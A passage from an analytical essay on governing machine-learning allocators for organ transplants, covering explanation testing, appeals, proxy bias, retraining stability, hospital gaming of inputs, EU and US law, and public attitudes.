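The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite in the same year, noting that doctors have long used treatments, such as aspirin, that they could show to work before anyone knew how. This is a fair defence of an opaque survival forecast, which can be checked by following up patients, but not of an opaque judgement about whom to put first.

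*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer precedent. The transplant community chose the matching algorithms used in modern kidney exchanges over older rules that everyone understood, even though clinicians cannot follow the algorithms' details. But only the search for matches is opaque. The goal, such as the largest number of transplants, can be stated in one sentence, and a second program can check whether a larger set of matches exists. A network trained on people's choices between patients has no stated goal to check its decisions against.

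Even a readable model can be poorly explained to patients. The UK liver formula is an ordinary regression, and staff still told Sarah Meredith that she wouldn't understand it. The developer should test the explanations with patient representatives by showing them pairs of candidates and asking which one ranked higher and what change would reverse the order.

The explanations must also be true, which the developer can test with matched pairs of records that are identical except for one fact. If a patient's rank is explained by three years of waiting, but deleting those years from the record leaves the rank unchanged, the explanation is false. The committee should withhold approval until the developer has accounted for every such contradiction.

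### Cases nobody foresaw

In the UK, doctors can appeal to a National Appeals Panel when a patient does not meet the criteria for joining the liver list. Each of the country's seven liver transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal, which cannot vote. Approval normally requires four votes. For the most urgent patients, the centres must reply within 12 hours.

From 2011 to 2020 the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a liver, and five-year survival among them was 90 percent, compared with about 83 percent nationally for adults having a planned first transplant. The comparison slightly favours the panel, because the panel chooses people with good prospects and half of those transplanted were under 40. But the written criteria would have excluded these patients, and the panel recognised that they could do well.

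The panel decides only whether someone may join the list, after which the usual ranking applies. In the United States, hospitals can also ask a review board for a higher score when the formula underrates a patient. Both routes depend on somebody noticing that the rule doesn't fit the patient. Written criteria make this easier to notice, because a patient who fails them is refused, and the refusal gives the doctor a reason to appeal. A learned allocator would give the same patient a rank that looks like any other, perhaps 212th, and the doctor might never suspect a problem.

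A learned allocator therefore needs a way to leave a patient unranked, and a panel to decide those cases. The simplest method is to leave a patient unranked whenever the training data contain too few similar patients. This will miss a patient whose rare disease doesn't show up in their blood tests, so doctors also need a right to appeal against any ranking.

The committee can test the allocator by asking transplant doctors who did not help develop it to invent extreme cases, such as a patient who needs three organs, one whose disease never appears in the training data, and one whose age was mistyped as 140. It can also take real cases from past appeals. The committee should withhold approval if the system ranks an impossible record as though it were valid, or if it gives a patient a rank that none of the doctors can defend.

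### Forbidden considerations that come back

Most of the 172 people in the UK surveyed for *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) thought that gender, social disadvantage, criminality and future contribution to society were irrelevant to who gets a liver. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that 78.6 percent of respondents would give priority to patients predicted to take their medicines reliably, but only 24.7 percent would use predictions about crime.

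A prediction that most people accept can bring in a factor that they reject. A model might predict who will take their medicines partly from missed appointments, and some people miss appointments because they can't afford the journey or can't leave work. The system would then penalise them for being poor, even though it had no data on income.

Matched pairs of records that differ only in a forbidden attribute can miss bias that enters through other facts. Suppose 60 percent of one ethnic group and 20 percent of another live in a certain district, and the model takes 5 points off everyone who lives there. The first group loses 3 points on average and the second loses 1. If the model never uses ethnicity, changing the ethnicity in a record will change nothing, and the system will pass the test. Changing the district reveals the 5-point penalty. Testers should vary the facts that tend to go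 with a forbidden attribute, such as district, insurance and hospital, both singly and together. They can also train a simple model to predict the attribute from the allocator's inputs. If its predictions are accurate, the inputs contain enough information for the allocator to infer the attribute.

The committee should then compare how long different groups would wait. Some gaps have causes that it accepts. For example, patients with type O blood wait longer, and type O is more common in some ethnic groups than in others. The committee should list these causes in advance, because a developer who adjusts for enough factors can make almost any gap disappear. Adjusting for hospital, for instance, would hide the effect of a rule that disadvantages every patient at the hospitals where poorer people register. The developer should report the gaps with and without adjustment.

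Unfairness to small groups is difficult to detect. If 40 percent of patients normally get an offer within three months, chance alone can move the figure by about 10 percentage points either way for a group of 100, and by about 3 points for a group of 1,000. A difference that is not statistically significant therefore doesn't prove that the allocator is fair. The committee should decide how large a disadvantage it would tolerate, perhaps 5 points, and refuse approval unless the evidence rules out anything larger. No feasible trial can do that for very small groups, so the committee will have to rely on matched pairs and a doctor's review of individual cases.

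Explicit rules have the same weakness, as the kidney function formula showed, but the offending term is usually easier to remove.

### Approving a retrained model

Retraining a model on another year of records can alter thousands of rankings without anyone having proposed a change. By contrast, when the OPTN's board changed the lung allocation weights in 2025, its critics knew what had changed and who had voted for it.

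*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), the position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, explains that medical regulators approve "locked" models, which stay fixed once released, and review periodic updates. It calls for a regulatory path for adaptive models, which keep learning while in use, and describes the current expectations for them as incomplete. The case for such a path is clear for a monitoring device that adjusts to one patient, but much weaker for an allocator, because two patients with identical records could be treated differently a week apart and neither could find out which version of the priorities had applied.

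Before approving a new version, the committee should see a comparison of the old and new rankings on a fixed set of past match runs and invented patients. The developer should first train the model twice on the same data, from different random starting points, to measure how much the rankings vary by chance. If the two copies rank different patients first in 8 match runs out of 100, then who gets the first offer in those 8 depends on chance in training. That may be enough reason to reject the system, or to require a method that gives more stable results.

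The remaining changes should match the reason for the update. If a new drug has improved survival for one group of patients, the update should move that group and keep everyone else in the same relative order. The committee should reject the new version if other patients change places for no stated reason, or if the exchange rate between two priorities has changed without a vote. A board could reasonably authorise small forecast updates in advance if someone outside the development team runs this comparison each time.

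### How hospitals will respond

The US heart rule of 2018 shows how hospitals change treatment when it affects a patient's rank. The rule put patients on a balloon pump in the second-highest of six urgency levels, and stable patients with a long-term implanted pump in the fourth. Anagnostides and colleagues cite research in which the share of patients supported by a balloon pump until transplant rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. The National Academies' figures are lower but show a similar jump. Unnecessary use puts patients at risk, because the balloon pump can reduce blood flow to the abdominal organs and bleeding complications are more common the longer it stays in.

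Anagnostides and colleagues call this the "device game", but they also say that the six levels are crude and that a doctor who upgrades a patient may be correcting for a danger the criteria miss. The records don't show which doctors are doing this and which are gaming the system. The rule clearly changed behaviour, since patients did not suddenly become three times as likely to need the pump in 2018. But some of the additional patients who received it may have deserved the higher rank.

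A learned allocator could remove the sharp boundaries between levels, but hospitals would still gain by changing any input they control. Retraining could then make things worse. Suppose 30 percent of patients on the pump would die within a month without a transplant. Hospitals then give the pump to a second group, twice as large, of whom only 6 percent would die. The average risk among pump patients falls to 14 percent. If a model retrained on these records had no other way to tell the two groups apart, it would roughly halve its estimate of the risk to the patients who needed the pump.

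Hospitals also affect which deaths the records contain. About 20 percent of US heart candidates between 2010 and 2024 left the waiting list for reasons other than a transplant or death. Hospitals recorded more than a third of these patients as too sick for a transplant and nearly a third as "Other". If the training data end when a patient leaves the list, deaths soon afterwards will be missing, and the model will underestimate how urgent such patients were.

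Keeping the model secret may not prevent gaming, because large hospitals see many match runs and could work out which inputs matter. Small hospitals and patients could not, so secrecy would give an advantage to the hospitals with the most data. It would also deprive patients of an explanation.

Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying less on facts that hospitals can manipulate, auditing a random sample of cases, and penalising unjustified device use. If auditors check 5 percent of upgrades and always recognise an unjustified one, the penalty must be more than 20 times the hospital's gain from the upgrade to deter it. But fear of a large penalty might lead doctors to withhold a pump from someone who needs it.

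Before launch, the committee should require a silent trial, in which the allocator ranks the candidates for every real organ while the current rule continues to decide. Doctors can review the cases where the two disagree, without knowing which ranking is the allocator's. The committee should withhold approval if the doctors often find the allocator's first choice indefensible, or if patients left waiting die at rates well above its forecasts.

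A silent trial can't show how hospitals will respond, because they have no reason to change a treatment to improve a rank that doesn't count. To test this, the committee could ask experienced transplant coordinators to try to raise the ranks of invented patients using only choices open to a real hospital. If a treatment that doesn't help a patient can move that patient ahead of someone sicker, the system isn't ready. The institution should track device use from the first week after launch and keep the old rule ready to restore.

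### Uses short of full control

A committee that rejects a learned allocator can still use a model to help choose weights, as the simulations did for the US lung score. The committee then publishes ordinary weights, so comment, appeals and later corrections work as before. The main danger is that members will defer to the model's recommended weights. They can reduce this risk by asking for several sets of weights, with the predicted results of each.

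Breaking ties is less safe than it sounds, because a points score rarely produces an exact tie. Someone has to decide how close two patients' scores must be to count as tied, and in the lung score even a one-point margin corresponds to about two and a half months of expected survival after transplant. The effects can also be uneven. When Freedman and colleagues used survey values only to break ties, hard-to-match patients bore nearly all the harm.

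A model could also flag unusual decisions, such as an offer that skips a patient for no recorded reason. This doesn't change the order of patients, but it can overload the reviewers. Suppose 10 decisions in 1,000 are faulty, and the model catches 8 of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the sound ones. Reviewers would receive about 58 cases, of which only about one in seven would be faulty. That may be acceptable for a review the next morning, but not when a surgeon is waiting for an answer. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues suggest that a model that discloses its weights could also give a transplant committee a reason to think again, much like the adviser proposed for the surgeon at 3 a.m.

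Ranking with human sign-off falls furthest short of the protection it seems to offer. A match run can list hundreds of candidates, and a reviewer with less than an hour cannot rework the list. Before relying on sign-off, the institution should plant some clearly wrong rankings among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve most of the wrong rankings, the system is making the decisions, even if the reviewers are formally responsible for them.

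### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include using representative data, keeping technical documentation and designing the system so that people can oversee it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements.

| Type of system | How an allocator could qualify | Duties apply from |
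|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | A public body, or someone acting for it, uses the system to decide access to essential services, including healthcare | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | The software counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by then | The design changes significantly after the relevant date | The date of that change |
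| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | The duties apply even without a design change | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Kourounis and colleagues expect most transplant AI to count as medical device software and, with rare exceptions, as high-risk. An allocator run by a public body may also fall under the listed high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) places a system that prioritises scarce home-care hours in this category, a close parallel to ranking patients for organs. Under the draft, adding a human reviewer or splitting a system into modules that look harmless separately does not alone take it out of the high-risk class. The Commission issued this text for consultation, so a committee should check the final version.

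The category matters to patients because the Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on listed high-risk uses, but not of decisions based on regulated products. Since 2018, EU data protection law has also restricted decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if whoever acts on the score relies heavily on it. Having a doctor routinely sign off on the score may therefore not be enough to avoid the restriction.

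The 2026 regulation also extends the circumstances in which organisations may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Such processing must be exceptional, strictly necessary and subject to safeguards, but developers can no longer assume that privacy law rules out the subgroup checks. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so these duties probably do not apply to a points score with weights set by a committee, but they may apply to one with fitted weights.

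In the United States, the Final Rule covers organ allocation policies however they rank patients, so a learned allocator would need the same public comment, projections and periodic review as a points score. It is unclear whether a network would meet the rule's call for objective and measurable criteria if nobody can list the criteria it uses. Age discrimination law would also apply.

A 2024 federal civil rights rule gave hospitals and other federally funded health providers until May 1, 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting discrimination. Agencies can revise such rules, so a committee should check the current text before relying on it.

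### What the public accepts

In the UK survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, 69.2 percent of respondents found AI acceptable in liver allocation, compared with 84.3 percent for medicine in general. Most expected AI to be more consistent than people (89 percent) and less biased (82 percent). But 73.3 percent thought it less likely to consider the details of individual cases, and 61.6 percent thought it would dehumanise healthcare. Of the concerns the survey measured, fear of dehumanisation most strongly predicted opposition.

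Respondents also divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, giving the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. This is some evidence against Rudin's view of what matters, although people may value an explanation more once they have lost a place on a list. Respondents were split on how to build the system: 40.7 percent preferred to train it on past human decisions, and 34.9 percent preferred to program it with stated objectives. They agreed much more about control, with 87.2 percent wanting a transplant committee to be able to override the system.

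The survey probably overstates support. The researchers deliberately asked about AI without offering a human alternative. Earlier studies had found that people prefer human decision-makers in medicine when all else is equal, although one study of kidney allocation found opinion fairly evenly split. The respondents were also reacting quickly to a subject most had never considered.

The most worrying result is that 10.5 percent of respondents said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI helped to allocate them. If donations fell by a tenth, each remaining organ would have to do about 11 percent more good to make up the loss. Some of these people might not have donated anyway, and survey answers are a poor guide to what people will do, so the result is a reason to measure the effect rather than a forecast of it. Trust can also fall without any AI, as Anagnostides and colleagues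 link a recent drop in registered US donors to lost confidence in the present system.

Later studies have surveyed more of the people affected. *Assessing knowledge and perception of artificial intelligence in solid organ transplantation* surveyed 218 French transplant patients and 92 professionals. Patients rated their own knowledge of AI at 2.4 out of 10 and professionals at 3.8, and only 20 of the patients knew of any use of AI in transplantation. Whether people who know so little about a system accept or reject it is weak evidence about whether it should be used. In *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a survey in several European countries about implanted defibrillators, patients accepted AI to support decisions but not to replace human judgement. Several of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees likewise wanted a person to make the final decision.

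A committee can reasonably conclude from these surveys that many people would tolerate AI in allocation if humans could overrule it. But no respondents had to say whether they approved of a particular system after seeing whom it would move down the list, as they would in public comment on a real proposal.

### The case for leaving the choice to people

The best arguments for leaving this choice to people would hold even if machines were accurate, and surveys can't settle the question. When two patients have good claims to one liver, whoever decides owes a justification to the patient who doesn't get it. Committee members can give one, and the public can question them, change their minds or replace them. If a learned allocator decides, the developer can point to the training data, the survey respondents can say that they only compared imaginary patients, and the hospital can say that it followed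 the system. Each of them may be right, and the patient has nobody to hold responsible. *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide* (Lazarus, 2026) makes accountability to people central to its case for human oversight.

People can also respond to new arguments. The evidence about dialysis and children's growth, for example, led the OPTN to change its kidney priorities. A model trained on earlier answers would have kept giving them until somebody retrained it, and people would first have had to judge that those answers were wrong. If ethical views improve through argument, letting a model trained on past views decide could slow that improvement.

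The distress of choosing may matter too. The interviewee who favoured a patient with a dependant over one who would live longer added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Someone who loses sleep over the choice has recognised that the other patient still had a claim. A system can produce the same ranking without anyone facing that fact, and a society that arranges never to face it may become careless about the patients it passes over.

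Finally, different people make different mistakes. One surgeon may undervalue older patients and another patients who drink, but a single national model would apply the same mistake to everyone on the list, and patients could not escape it by going to another hospital.

These are strong arguments, but they apply less well to organ allocation than to a surgeon choosing at the bedside. In the United States, a computer already ranks patients by formula, and the clearest recent failure came from people using discretion to skip the list. A published points score also applies its mistakes to everybody. The arguments therefore support having people choose the priorities in public, answer for them and hear appeals, but give little support to letting coordinators or surgeons pick patients case by case. A committee that accepts these arguments could still use a model to propose weights or find errors,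 but it should refuse one that ranks patients for reasons its members have never seen and could not defend to the patient ranked second.
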